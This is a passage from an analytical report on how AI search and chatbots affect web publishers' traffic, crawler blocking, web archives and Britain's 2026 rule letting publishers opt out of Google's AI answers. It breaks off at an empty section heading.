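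The association campaigns for publishers and benefits from an alarming number. Another trade body, IAB Europe, which represents the online advertising industry, reported less damage. Its *Shifting Paths to Publisher Content* (2026) covers hundreds of European sites that carry advertising. It found a "modest" fall over a year in the share of traffic from search, with large losses in some subjects and gains in others. Visits from AI services were negligible.

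Search visits can fall sharply while their share of all visits barely changes, though. Suppose a site gets 40 of its 100 visits from search, and a year later gets 30 from search and 50 from elsewhere. Search visits have fallen by a quarter, but their share has slipped only from 40 to 37.5 percent. IAB Europe presents its figures as early evidence and adds that there is no consensus yet on the size of the effect in Europe. Like the British study, it has no unaffected group of sites for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of AI from other causes.

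### Thirty large news sites

In *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, Zhao and Berman (2026) followed 30 of the largest English-language news sites, including CNN, The New York Times and Business Insider. They used traffic estimates from the analytics companies SimilarWeb and Semrush.

Traffic to these sites declined moderately, in two steps. In early 2023 it dropped slightly and stayed lower because direct visits (from people who type the address or use a bookmark) fell, while visits from search held steady. After May 2024 both kinds fell. An earlier version of the paper, which PPC Land covered, found a decline only after August 2024, so whether the early drop appears depends on the method.

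ChatGPT probably didn't cause that early drop, because it was less than two months old and couldn't report current events. The later decline is hard to attribute to one cause because Google both expanded Overviews and changed its ranking in August 2024. Overviews don't directly explain the fall in direct visits, since they only take clicks from search results. Either fewer people were discovering these sites through search and coming back, or something else was also driving readers away.

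Many publishers responded to AI by blocking its crawlers in robots.txt, the file in which a site states which crawlers may fetch its pages. Of the 30 sites Zhao and Berman studied, 24 did so, most of them in the second half of 2023. Because the sites began blocking at different times, Zhao and Berman could compare each one with sites that had not blocked yet or never did. In the first six weeks after a block, weekly visits fell by about 7 percent relative to the comparison sites, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 13 percent.

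They checked whether visits had fallen only because the blocked crawlers were no longer being counted. Comscore, which records the browsing of a panel of American households, counts only people, and its data gave nearly the same estimate, though with a margin of error that includes zero. They also assigned the blocks to random dates 50 times, and no draw produced as large a fall.

The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and it did not appear at publishers ranked 101 to 500 by traffic. Revisions have also reduced the estimate well below the 23 percent that PPC Land reported.

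The proposed explanation is weak too. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mention a blocked publisher less often, so fewer people think of visiting it. But a block only stops a crawler from collecting new pages, and in 2023 almost all chatbots answered from text collected long before. A block could hardly have changed those answers within six weeks. This result is not a strong basis for a small publisher's decision about blocking.

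### Did large publishers cut back?

If lost visits lead to less writing, publishers should be producing fewer pages and hiring fewer writers. Zhao and Berman find only partial support for this. The number of new text pages the Internet Archive recorded on these sites fell moderately, while the number of images rose substantially. Job advertisements for writers and editors declined more slowly than those for other roles, so their share of the total increased.

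They also compared the code of the publishers' pages with that of the 100 largest retail sites. After November 2022, news pages gained 68 percent more interactive elements, such as buttons and forms, and 50 percent more advertising and tracking components, relative to the retailers. The number of sections labeled as articles in the code fell by 31 percent. That decline is statistically uncertain, and a redesign can change the labels without reducing the number of stories.

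Zhao and Berman interpret the changes as a move toward material that chatbots cannot easily copy. The increase in advertising is simpler to explain, because a publisher with fewer visits tries to earn more from each one. The pages remain available to readers but become more cluttered.

Job advertisements do not record layoffs. Business Insider, one of the 30 sites, cut 21 percent of its staff in May 2025 after losing more than half of its search traffic. Cuts on that scale may be unusual, at least when the aim is to replace people with AI. In the Reuters Institute's survey of 280 media managers from 51 countries, 67 percent said they had not cut any jobs because of AI so far, 16 percent had cut a few, and 9 percent had added some.

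These 30 sites are also the least likely to stop publishing, because they are well known and several sell subscriptions. The pressure should show up first at sites that depend on visitors who find them through search.

### People who take up a chatbot

Padilla, Lam and colleagues (2025) studied readers instead of sites in *The Impact of LLM Adoption on Online User Behavior*. They used Comscore's records of desktop browsing in 2022 and 2023 to identify 2,041 American households that began using ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing Chat or Google's Bard and continued for at least three weeks in a row. Households started at different times, so those that had not yet started served as the comparison group.

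UCLA Anderson Review reports that generative AI adopters searched as much as before for about 20 weeks, then searched less, eventually falling to 21.7 percent below their earlier average. They asked search engines fewer questions but still used them to find particular websites by name.

The team ranked all websites by size and divided them into four groups with about equal total traffic. The top group contained seven sites and the bottom group about 4.5 million. Traffic from adopters to the bottom group fell 41.8 percent, while their traffic to the 500 largest sites did not fall significantly. Adopters also saw fewer display ads, which fund many small sites. Visits to education sites and Stack Overflow fell, but the team found no effect on Wikipedia or Reddit.

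The 41.8 percent decline applies only to chatbot adopters, who in 2023 were 2.7 percent of the 74,940 panel members active enough to study. If adopters had visited small sites about as much as everyone else, and nobody else changed their browsing, those sites lost only about 1 percent of their traffic. If a third of all users took up chatbots and reacted in the same way, the loss would be about 14 percent. The bottom group also includes shops, clubs and company pages, so the figure is not specific to publishers.

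The study also does not measure harm to news. Chatbots had almost no access to current news at the time, and Padilla and colleagues used traffic to news, shopping and email sites to control for how much each person was online.

That control is weak from the 20th week on, the period that matters most. Traffic to the control sites fell by an estimated 778 page requests a week in that period, more than the 649 that the average household had made before adopting. The margin of error was about 1,600 in either direction, so the team cannot rule out that adopters were using their desktop computers much less by then for unrelated reasons, which would also have reduced their visits to small sites. The steady traffic at the 500 largest sites is some evidence against this.

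*Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026), which used Comscore data up to 2024, is more hopeful. After people took up a chatbot, the number of different websites they visited rose and stayed higher, and their searches increased briefly. The team also recorded the browsing of 308 people in 2025. Their visits to outside sites from a chatbot were no more concentrated on a few well-known sites than their visits from a search.

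Both findings can be true, since a person can visit more sites but open fewer pages on each. The period also matters, because chatbots rarely linked to sources in 2023 and often do now. But people may also start using a chatbot when they begin a course or a new job, which would lead them to unfamiliar sites anyway. The preliminary draft by Gholami and colleagues is therefore better evidence that chatbot users still browse widely than that chatbots are the reason.

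### Pages that no longer pay

Publishers' plans give some idea of which pages will disappear. The Reuters Institute asked managers whether they would put more or less effort into each kind of work, and subtracted the percentage answering "less" from the percentage answering "more". Original investigations and reporting on the ground scored +91, analysis +82 and human stories +72. Service journalism (practical advice) scored −42, general news −38, and evergreen pages (those that stay useful for years, such as travel guides and product reviews) −32.

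The plans match the British traffic figures, in which how-to guides lost the most traffic. They also match the break-even example from the opening section, where a page stopped being worth writing once it lost a third of its search visits. The small publishers in Chartbeat's data lost 60 percent on average, so AI would need to have caused only a little more than half of that loss to make such a page not worth writing.

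A walking guide by someone who has done the walk is harder to replace than another TV listing, which few readers would miss.

By making production cheaper, AI will save some news pages that would otherwise close. Newsquest, a British regional publisher, has more than 30 reporters who use an AI tool to draft up to 30 stories a day, which they check and extend. Velora Cycling, a specialist news site, is run by one former editor who uses AI for much of the drafting. The same tools also help people who add no reporting. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 4,000 AI-powered fake news sites, which he says were built to exploit Google's ranking.

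### Closures and layoffs

Several publishers blame AI for their troubles. AdExchanger's *The AI Search Reckoning Is Dismantling Open Web Traffic* collects some of the best-known cases, and the details often suggest more than one cause.

The Planet D, a travel blog founded in 2008, lost half its traffic in the months after Google launched Overviews in May 2024. It laid off staff, lost 90 percent of its remaining traffic and closed in 2025. Overviews alone could hardly have caused a total loss of about 95 percent. Mail Online reported a larger drop in clicks on searches with an Overview than Agarwal and Sen found. The share of searchers who clicked fell from 13 to 5 percent on desktop computers and from 20 to 7 percent on phones. Even with a drop that large, a blog with an Overview on every one of its searches would keep more than a third of its visits from Google. A lower search ranking probably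 caused much of the remaining loss.

Charleston Crafted, a home improvement blog, lost 70 percent of its traffic and 65 percent of its advertising revenue between March and May 2024. Most of that period fell before Overviews became standard in the United States, so Google's March 2024 ranking update, which sent many more searchers to Reddit, is the more likely cause.

The music site Stereogum lost 70 percent of its advertising revenue in 2025. Its founder, Scott Lapatine, mostly blamed Google's AI Overviews but also said that Facebook and X had begun showing fewer links. Chartbeat's figures support the second complaint, since visits from both networks were more than 40 percent lower in November 2025 than in May 2023. That decline came before the fall in search traffic, and visits from both recovered slightly in 2025.

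Larger companies have also pointed to falling search traffic. Business Insider's 55 percent loss of search visits is measured from April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release, so part of it may predate AI answers. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026, citing the "decimation of search traffic", according to UCLA Anderson Review.

These accounts come from reporters looking for publishers in trouble. They show that some sites closed after losing their search visitors, but not how many closed because of AI or how many new ones opened. The ranking changes also make it harder to assign blame, because a site that Google demotes when searchers prefer another has lost to ordinary competition, unlike a site that loses readers to a summary of its own pages.

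### Newsletters, video and subscriptions

Some publishers can survive with far fewer visitors from Google. People Inc., which owns a large group of American magazines, lost 70 percent of its Google search traffic in two years, but its digital revenue still grew, though slowly, according to AdExchanger. The company has been looking for income that does not depend on visits to its sites.

Other publishers are doing the same. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 76 percent of commercial publishers named subscriptions and memberships as an important source of revenue, 68 percent named display advertising, and 54 percent named events. On the same scale used for kinds of work, managers scored video at +79, YouTube at +74 and TikTok at +56, but traditional search optimization at −25 and X at −52. Axios is investing in newsletters and events, and formats its articles so that chatbots will pick them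 up. Stereogum is adding paid tiers and a tip jar.

Moving to subscriptions, newsletters or YouTube can save a publisher and still shrink the open web. Subscribers' articles sit behind a paywall, and a newsletter goes to people who already know the writer. A YouTube video is free to watch, but a reader can't skim it for one fact, and the publisher has only moved from one Google service to another.

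Subscriptions are also a much better option for some publishers than for others. In the survey, 53 percent of managers were confident about their own company's prospects, but only 38 percent were confident about journalism's. The confident ones included upmarket publishers whose subscribers come to them directly. A home improvement blog has little chance of selling a subscription to someone who came once, from a search, to learn how to patch a wall.

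## Blocking crawlers and closing sites

A publisher that cannot support itself on subscriptions can still refuse to supply the AI systems that answer readers' questions in its place. Publishers usually do this through a file called robots.txt. To keep OpenAI from collecting its text for training, a publisher lists OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, in the file and disallows every page. These rules are only requests. The engineers who standardized the format wrote that they "are not a form of access authorization", as Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*. Other measures enforce the refusal, but they also keep out more people.

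| Measure | How it works | Asks or enforces | Who else it can shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Lists the pages that a named crawler should not fetch | Asks | Archives and researchers who comply |
| Terms of service | Forbid crawling or AI use | Ask, though they may support a lawsuit | Researchers who comply |
| Network block | Recognizes a crawler and withholds the page | Enforces, if it recognizes the crawler | Archives, small search engines, some human visitors |
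| Login or paywall | Demands an account or payment | Enforces | Every reader without an account |

A network provider such as Cloudflare, which sits between a site and its visitors, recognizes a crawler by its declared name, its internet address or the way its browser behaves. The provider can then return an error, a CAPTCHA or fake pages, as Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. The default matters because many site owners would never have blocked crawlers themselves. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists, who have strong reasons to keep their work out of training data, and 59 percent had never heard of robots.txt.

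### Training, search and live answers

AI companies crawl for three purposes, and several use a differently named crawler for each. OpenAI's GPTBot collects text for training, OAI-SearchBot builds the index from which ChatGPT cites pages, and ChatGPT-User fetches pages when they are needed to answer a user's question. Anthropic divides its crawlers the same way. A site can therefore block the training crawlers and still appear as a source in AI answers. If it also blocks the other two kinds, it may lose those citations, according to Search Engine Journal.

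Googlebot collects pages for both Google's search engine and the training of its Gemini models. A site can keep its pages out of the training by listing the name Google-Extended in robots.txt, but Googlebot still collects them. No crawler is called Google-Extended, so a network provider cannot block it, and Liu's team found that such providers could not stop AI training by Google, Meta or the data company Webz.io. Listing Google-Extended also has no effect on AI Overviews. In January 2026, a publisher that wanted to stay out of them had to give up the preview text under its links or block Googlebot and leave Google's results.

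### How many sites refuse

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), the best-known count of sites that restrict crawlers, audited 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to three public training collections. The researchers, from the Data Provenance Initiative, used the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine to reconstruct each site's robots.txt month by month from 2016 to April 2024. They measured the sites' size in tokens, the word fragments that models read.

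In mid-2023, about 1 percent of the tokens in the three collections came from sites that fully refused an AI-related crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5 to 7 percent. Among the roughly 4,000 largest sources it rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent, and on news sites from 3 to nearly 45 percent. Terms of service restricted 45 percent of the tokens in C4, one of the collections, though most crawlers ignore such terms.

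These figures overstate what any one developer lost, because the team counted a site as closed if it refused even one of the organizations they tracked. Among the largest sources in C4, sites holding 25.9 percent of the tokens refused OpenAI, compared with 9.8 percent for Google's AI crawler and 4.1 percent for Meta.

Later studies count sites instead of tokens, and each covers a different sample. Tobitt's *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (2026) describes an analysis of the largest British and American news sites. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from a standards body for the news industry, keeps a running count that covers about 500 publishers. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026) covers 11,100 landing pages of all kinds, and Mehri's team sampled young software and finance companies.

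| Sites counted | Date | Share refusing at least one AI crawler |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 100 largest UK and US news sites (Tobitt) | January 2026 | 79% (training crawlers) |
| Newspapers (Zyte) | 2026 | 64% |
| About 500 publishers (IPTC) | November 2026 | 49% |
| Sites of all kinds (Zyte) | 2026 | 12.7% |
| 569 startups (Mehri and colleagues) | October 2026 | 3.2% (training crawlers) |

Sites often refuse AI crawlers when text is their main product, and rarely do when the text is there to attract customers. Refusal has also become more common among large news sites. In February 2024, 58 percent of the biggest in Britain and the United States (61 of 106) refused at least one AI crawler, and in January 2026 the share was 79 percent. Liu's team found that restrictions on popular sites in general surged and then grew slowly up to October 2024, and that a few sites had lifted theirs, probably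 after signing licensing deals.

All these counts rely on robots.txt and miss blocks by network providers, so they probably understate blocking since Cloudflare changed its default. Some of the counts also come from companies with a commercial interest. Zyte sells scraping tools, and Mehri's company sells measurements of visibility in AI answers.

In the January analysis, 71 percent of news sites also blocked at least one crawler used for search or live answers. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who runs search strategy at The Telegraph, gave the reason as "almost no value exchange", since chatbots send few readers. A publisher therefore loses little by disappearing from their citations.

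Blocking also changes the mix of sites available to crawlers. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60 percent of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. Suppose a crawler that obeys refusals starts with 900 reputable sites and 100 misinformation sites. If every refusal applied to it, it would be left with 360 reputable sites and 91 misinformation sites, and the misinformation share would rise from 10 to about 20 percent. The real shift is smaller, since a site that refuses one crawler may admit another, and developers can license reputable news.

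### Do the crawlers obey?

Liu's team set up websites that disallowed crawlers in robots.txt and monitored the visits. The crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl that visited obeyed the file, but Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, did not. Mehri and colleagues cite another controlled study, in which compliance varied by type of crawler and fell as the instructions became stricter.

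*State of the AI Bots* (2025), by TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge crawlers, found that 13 percent of AI requests in the second quarter of 2025 violated robots.txt, four times the earlier share. By the fourth quarter the share was 30 percent, according to Digiday. The share can rise without any crawler behaving worse if sites put more pages off limits. A crawler that ignores robots.txt and fetches 1,000 pages at random will break the rules about 100 times if a tenth of all pages are off limits, and about 300 times if three tenths are.

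In December 2025 OpenAI removed from its documentation the statement that ChatGPT-User complies with robots.txt, according to PPC Land. OpenAI and Perplexity now say that the file may not apply when a user's question triggers the visit, and Google took the same position in March 2026. Anthropic says that all three of its crawlers obey robots.txt. ChatGPT-User had obeyed the file in Liu's tests, but sites can no longer count on it to do so.

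A person who opens a page in a browser doesn't consult robots.txt either, so the companies' argument has some merit. But that person sees the site's ads and may follow its links, while someone who reads a chatbot's summary usually does neither. Live visits also matter more each year. Training crawlers still make up 67.5 percent of AI-driven traffic, but Fortune (2026) reports that their share is shrinking.

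TollBit found that the number of sites blocking or redirecting AI crawlers rose 336 percent in the year to mid-2025. Some crawlers imitate human visitors to avoid being blocked.

### The load on open sites

Some sites restrict crawlers because of the cost of serving them. Wikimedia lets anyone copy its content, so it does not object in principle to AI companies reading it. But the bandwidth it uses for images, video and other media grew by 50 percent between January 2024 and April 2025, mostly because of scrapers, as Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) report in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*.

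Human readers mostly want the same popular pages, so Wikimedia keeps copies of those in data centers near them. Crawlers read everything, including obscure pages that only the core data centers hold, and those requests cost much more to serve. As a result, bots cause most of Wikimedia's expensive traffic, although people account for most page views. By the foundation's figures, a bot's page view is about three and a half times as likely to be expensive as a person's.

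The steady load also leaves less room for sudden surges in visitors. When former president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, many people played a 90-minute recording of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Wikimedia's network traffic doubled from its normal level, and for about an hour some of its connections filled up, so pages loaded slowly for some users.

Wikimedia may have made the problem worse. A Wikipedia editor commented under the article that the foundation had offered no bulk download of its media files for over a decade, so a company that wanted them all had no polite way to get them. Mueller replied that bots also scrape text that Wikimedia offers in bulk, probably because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site. If both are right, a bulk download of media files would remove only part of the load.

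Smaller projects have less money to absorb such traffic. According to Willison, Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, reported in 2024 that one crawler had downloaded 73 terabytes in a month and cost it $5,000 in bandwidth. *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable* describes code repositories that slowed down or crashed. These are individual reports, and nobody has measured how many projects are affected or what they spend in total.

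On the publishers' sites that TollBit monitors, AI bots made one visit for every 31 human visits at the end of 2025, up from about one for every 200 at the start of the year. For a newspaper, serving these bots probably still costs little compared with the loss of readers. The burden is heaviest on sites with many pages that few people read.

### Shutting out archives and researchers

Rules aimed at AI companies also stop organizations that copy the web for other reasons. In January 2026, Deck and Tameez found 241 news sites that refused at least one crawler associated with the Internet Archive. By May they had found 382, of which 342 were local outlets (*More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access*, 2026). Many belong to five large American chains: USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing.

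The increase overstates the change in those months because the second count covered more crawler names and more sites. The list also includes sites that block a crawler name the Archive says it does not use. But several prominent sites certainly do block the Archive. In late 2025, The New York Times began what the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, called a "hard block", according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. Reddit also blocks the Archive, and heise's *Fighting AI training* lists El País and Le Monde as well.

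The publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive instead of from the original sites. No publisher confirmed to Deck and Tameez that this had happened through the Wayback Machine, but a 2023 Washington Post analysis found data from the Internet Archive in major AI training sets. The Internet Archive says it limits the rate of requests and watches for scraping.

Blocking archive crawlers hurts people who need old news. A journalist who covers a part of New York State with few working newspapers told petition organizers that this reporting depends on archived stories from outlets that have closed. A publisher may keep its own copies, but a chain that shuts a local paper has little reason to keep the website running. Lifting a block later will not recover pages that went offline before anyone saved them.

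Common Crawl, whose archive supplies many AI developers, runs the crawler that publishers in IPTC's count block most often. Of those publishers, 41.3 percent block it, compared with 38.1 percent for GPTBot and 10.6 percent for the Internet Archive's main crawler. In April 2026, CNN, NBC and USA Today were among 20 publishers that had opted out of Common Crawl, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

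Opting out stops new copies, but removing old ones is harder. In July 2023, The New York Times asked Common Crawl to delete its articles, after counting at least 16 million records from its sites. In November 2025, The Atlantic reported that many were still in the dataset. Press Gazette reported that Common Crawl's director, Rich Skrenta, denied misleading publishers and said the dataset makes removal slow and complex.

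Researchers lose data when publishers leave these archives. Visokay's team and Pew Research Center both used Common Crawl to estimate the machine-written share of the web. Longpre's team could trace the spread of blocking only because the Wayback Machine had saved old robots.txt files. As news sites drop out, samples from the archives will contain less journalism and become less representative of the web.

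Small search engines are also at a disadvantage. In IPTC's count, 23.6 percent of publishers block the crawler of the search company You.com and 16.7 percent block the one that fetches pages for DuckDuckGo's AI answers. Only 1.2 percent block Microsoft's Bingbot, although Bing's index also supplies Microsoft's Copilot. Publishers can't give up a large search engine, whatever else it does with their pages, but they lose almost nothing by blocking a small one. Blocking rules therefore tend to protect the companies that already have the most data.

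### Damage or defense

Publishers who block AI crawlers have a reasonable case. Anthony Katsur, head of IAB Tech Lab, the advertising industry's technical standards body, argues that no market for articles will form while AI companies can take them for free. He also argues that it is not too late to block, because AI systems must return to a site to keep their answers current. Blocking also seems to do publishers little harm, since the drop in visits that Zhao and Berman measured faded within months.

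A line in robots.txt also leaves the page open to every human reader. Most of the refusals counted above have therefore closed pages only to some machines, and the public loses mainly when one of those machines is useful.

Blocks on the Internet Archive do cause such a loss, and AI is part of the cause, because publishers name it as their reason. The benefit to publishers is doubtful, since an AI company that would copy articles from the Archive against its terms of use could also disguise its crawler on the original site. The blocks help only publishers whose own defenses are strong, as those of the Times may be. The digital rights group EFF calls blocking the Archive the wrong response, because the Archive is not building commercial AI. J. Emory Parker, a data editor at the health news site Stat, wrote, "This absolutely sucks. It’s also rational", as quoted by Nieman Lab.

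The Guardian lets the Internet Archive's crawler save its articles but keeps them out of the Archive's bulk-access service and filters them from the Wayback Machine's public pages, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). This makes the articles harder for readers to access today but preserves copies that the Guardian can release later.

Logins and paywalls do more damage than blocking crawlers, because they also shut out people. There is little evidence on whether paywalls have spread faster since 2022. Longpre's team recorded which sites had paywalls, but only at a single date. Publishers also had reasons to charge long before ChatGPT, and The New York Times has done so since 2011. The Reuters Institute's survey shows that most commercial publishers now count on subscriptions, but it doesn't show that more of them do than before. The clearest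 recent move toward closure is Reddit's push for logins, which followed a fall in its visits from search.

Researchers could fill this gap by using the Wayback Machine to check which saved articles are cut off by a paywall and when the paywall first appeared, but only for sites that still allow its crawler.

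## The UK rule that lets publishers leave Google's AI answers

Publishers lose little by refusing OpenAI's crawlers, because chatbots send them few readers. Refusing Google was much riskier, because a site that wanted to stay out of AI Overviews had to give up the preview text under its ordinary links or leave Google's results.

On June 3, 2026, Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), ordered Google to let publishers leave its AI answers without that penalty. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) sets out the order and the reasons for it.

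The CMA made the rule under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets it give a company "strategic market status" in an activity where the company has substantial and entrenched market power, and then set rules for its conduct. Google received that status for general search in October 2025. The status does not imply that Google broke the law, so the CMA did not have to prove an abuse. It had to show that the rule served the Act's objectives, in this case fair dealing and transparency, and that its drawbacks were not out of proportion to its aim. Judge Mehta had refused a similar remedy in the American search case for lack of evidence. The CMA conceded that it could not state the benefits precisely, but judged them potentially very large. Google replied that the CMA had overstated the share of news sites' visits that come from search.

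### What Google must do

Google must let publishers withhold pages from grounding, in which a model reads pages to answer a particular question, and from training, in which it learns from them in advance. The rule covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and products outside search, such as the Gemini assistant. The CMA's January proposal left out fine-tuning (extra training that adapts a model to a particular task) of the models behind Google's AI search features. Publishers objected that Google could fine-tune a model on pages they had withdrawn from grounding, and the CMA added fine-tuning to the final rule.

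Google does not have to remove pages from models already trained on them. It may not pay another company to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may use withdrawn pages that appear in open-source datasets, because anyone can use those datasets. A publisher that wants to prevent this also has to keep its pages out of the datasets, which is one more reason to block archives such as Common Crawl.

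Google may not use the opt-out as a ranking signal, or display a site's ordinary search results differently because of it. The rule covers only answers shown to UK users, so the CMA added a provision against retaliation elsewhere, such as ranking the site lower in other countries. The rule protects publishers anywhere in the world whose pages Google uses in those answers, and "publisher" means anyone who puts material on the web, including a hobby blogger. The CMA reasoned that if some sites could not opt out, they might gain readers from those that did.

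Many publishers also wanted separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google answered that the two are merging, and the CMA decided that extra controls would make the choice harder to understand. It did insist that publishers be able to withdraw individual pages. Google had argued that this would mean crawling sites constantly, but the CMA saw no evidence for that.

Google must take reasonable steps to credit pages clearly and accurately in its AI answers, and must give readers a clear way to open those pages. The CMA dropped a plan to make Google report how accurate the answers are, because it thought that figures for Google alone could disadvantage the company if nobody could compare them with its rivals' figures. Outside tests, such as the one by Xu and colleagues, therefore remain the main public check on the answers' accuracy.

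Google must also tell publishers how often their pages appear in its AI features and how often people click, as combined totals across those features. It must label the visits that come from those features, so a publisher can compare how long these visitors stay, or how many subscribe, with its other visitors from Google. That would let publishers check Google's claim that AI answers bring better visits.

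Most of these duties took effect on December 3, 2026, and the page-level controls must follow by March 3, 2027, nine months after the decision. Google must report to the CMA every six months in the first year, and once a year after that if the CMA is satisfied. The reports must include data on how much publishers use each control, and the CMA expects Google to publish at least a summary. The CMA declined requests from several publishers and trade bodies for an independent audit at the start, but it can order one later if it has concerns.

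### One crawler or two

Many publishers had asked for a stronger rule that would require Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, as OpenAI does. They could then block the AI crawler themselves and see in their own server logs what it had collected, without relying on a setting that Google runs.

The CMA agreed that separate crawlers could work as well as better controls but rejected them as too costly. Googlebot did about half of all web crawling in May 2025, so a second crawler on that scale would be expensive for Google. The extra load on each site would be small but would add up across the billions of websites in Google's index. The CMA also noted that publishers would still have to trust Google, which would keep a copy of every page for search and could pass it to its AI products. That is a good reason not to expect much from separate crawlers, though they would have given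 publishers some evidence of their own.

### Google's switch

After the January proposal, Google announced in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that it was exploring an opt-out. On the day of the decision, it began testing one, a switch in Search Console, its free tool for site owners. According to Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, sites that use the switch get no visits from AI features, and Google does not count the choice when ranking its other results. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Google made the switch available worldwide on August 31. The UK rule did not require a worldwide release, but the CMA had expected that a broader rollout might save Google the cost of running a separate system for one country.

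The data came more slowly. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (June 2026) describes reports that showed how often a site's pages appeared in AI features, but not how often people clicked. According to Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, a search specialist at a large lifestyle publisher suspected that Google was withholding click data because there were so few clicks. Google began adding clicks to the reports on December 1, two days before the deadline.

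### Who has left

Few publishers seem to have used the switch so far. Chris Dicker, whose company owns the site Trusted Reviews, said "everyone is holding off" because publishers did not want to turn off a source of visits they could not measure. An executive at The Economist said in the fall that its team had not tested the switch either. At a conference in June, speakers had told publishers it would be a "travesty" if none of them tried it (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google*).

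Publishers have another reason to wait besides the missing data. A single switch controls AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Google Discover, and Google has begun placing Top Stories, its row of news headlines, inside some AI Overviews. Southern (2026) warned in *AI Opt-Out May Cost Sites A Google Top Stories Spot* that a news site that opts out could therefore lose its place in those Top Stories, though Google has not confirmed this.

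Stuart Forrest, who used to run audience development at the magazine publisher Bauer, told Digiday that he expects Google to present low use of the switch as proof that publishers are happy with AI search. Low use would be weak proof of that, because sites are included unless they opt out. The CMA plans to treat use of the switch as a sign of whether publishers can make a real choice, so low use could also count against Google.

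The evidence on sites that leave comes from a few small tests. The site that estimated it had been getting 21 percent of its clicks from Google's AI features may have received more clicks on its ordinary links after it left, according to Southern. A rise at one site could easily be normal variation.

The new click data is inconclusive. Google says half of the sites that appear daily in its AI search features have a higher click-through rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, checked several sites and found a lower rate on most, but says they are not a fair sample of the web. All of these sites appeared in AI features more often in the second of two periods, but the click-through rate fell on most. In Discover, AI features typically accounted for a large share of a site's appearances but a much smaller share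 of its clicks.

Both comparisons leave out the clicks that an AI answer prevented. Suppose a site gets 100 clicks from Google, 10 of them through AI features. The report shows the publisher the 10 clicks it could lose by leaving, but not how many of those readers would arrive through an ordinary link instead, or how many other people never clicked because the Overview answered their question.

### Two publishers and one summary

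An invented example shows why publishers may stay in AI Overviews even if they would all do better without it. Two publishers are the only sources on a subject, and each would get 100 visits if Google showed no summary. The table shows how many visits one of them gets.

| | The other publisher stays in | The other publisher leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **This publisher stays in** | 60 | 65 |
| **This publisher leaves** | 55 | 100 |

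If both publishers stay in Google's AI answers, the summary reduces each to 60 visits. If only one leaves, Google can still write the summary from the other's pages. The publisher that left loses the clicks it got from being cited and drops to 55, while the other rises to 65. If both leave, Google has nothing to summarize and each gets 100. The fall from 100 to 60 and the 5 visits from citations are close to what Agarwal and Sen measured.

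Each publisher does best by making the same choice as the other. If both are in Google's AI answers, neither gains by leaving alone, so they may both stay even though each would get 40 more visits if they left together. Both leaving is also stable, because a publisher that came back alone would fall from 100 visits to 65.

With only two publishers, leaving is a small risk. A publisher that leaves loses 5 visits if the other stays and gains 35 if the other leaves too, so it gets more visits on average when the chance that the other leaves is above one in eight. But one remaining source is enough to keep the summary, so leaving becomes much riskier as the number of sources grows. If a publisher had 100 rivals who decided independently, with the same gains and losses, each rival would have to be about 98 percent likely to leave before leaving made sense.

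Most subjects have far more than 100 sources, and some of those sources will never leave Google's AI answers. Wikipedia's license lets anyone reuse its articles, and a model can also answer from what it learned in training. Publishers could try to leave together, but such an agreement among competitors might raise questions under competition law.

A publisher with facts that nobody else has is in a better position. If a local paper is the only one to report on a council meeting, it can remove the AI summary by opting out, even if no other publisher does. The page-level controls due in March would let it withdraw that report and keep its weather page in Google's AI answers. It loses this advantage once a site that hasn't opted out rewrites the story.

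Agarwal and Sen draw a similar conclusion from their experiment. They think publishers should be able to opt out, but that doing so does not bring back lost visits because the Overview still appears. They overstate the loss when they write that a publisher is unlikely to receive any traffic when an Overview appears, whether it opts in or out, since people in their experiment still made about 37 clicks per 100 such searches. Their main argument doesn't depend on that claim.

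They also worry that appearing in Overviews could, over time, help a site's ordinary ranking. The CMA's rule stops Google from using the opt-out itself as a ranking signal, but it may not prevent an indirect effect. For example, a site that fewer people see might earn fewer links from other sites and so rank lower. Agarwal and Sen suggest remedies that protect visits directly, such as making source links much more prominent. Unlike the opt-out, a design change would help publishers without requiring them to act together.

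### Why the regulator put off payment

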